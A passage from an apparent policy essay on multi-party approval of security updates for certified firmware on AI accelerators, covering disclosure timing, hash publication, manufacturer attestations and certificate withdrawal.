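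Security repairs create a harder problem because each approver has to learn about the flaw, and a rival's intelligence service could use that knowledge before the repair reached every device. With a 45-day review, it would have at least 45 days to attack. The approvers could shorten the review, or restrict the details to a few people in each state. Nikitin and colleagues allow a company to withhold its source code from everyone except build verifiers who have signed non-disclosure agreements, but such an agreement would not restrain an intelligence service.

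Publishing the source code at release helps outsiders check the repair, but it also helps attackers target devices that have not installed it. The developers could publish the update's hash in the log at once and the source a few weeks later, much as Apple may delay publishing its server software. Nobody could then secretly replace the update file, but owners would have to run the update for those weeks before outside experts could read its code.

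Regulators also rely on statements from manufacturers. OIML asks the manufacturer to attest that an instrument has no hidden functions, and carmakers assess their own updates. A false statement can bring penalties in a country where the manufacturer does business. Those penalties are a weaker deterrent if the manufacturer's own government ordered the hidden function, so approvers would need to repeat the assessment from the source code.

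Withdrawing a certificate puts pressure on a vendor whose customers have to buy certified products, but it would not deter an owner who wanted to keep a flawed version of the safety firmware. Removing that version from the accepted list would affect the owner only if the accelerator also lost its licence or an inspector visited.
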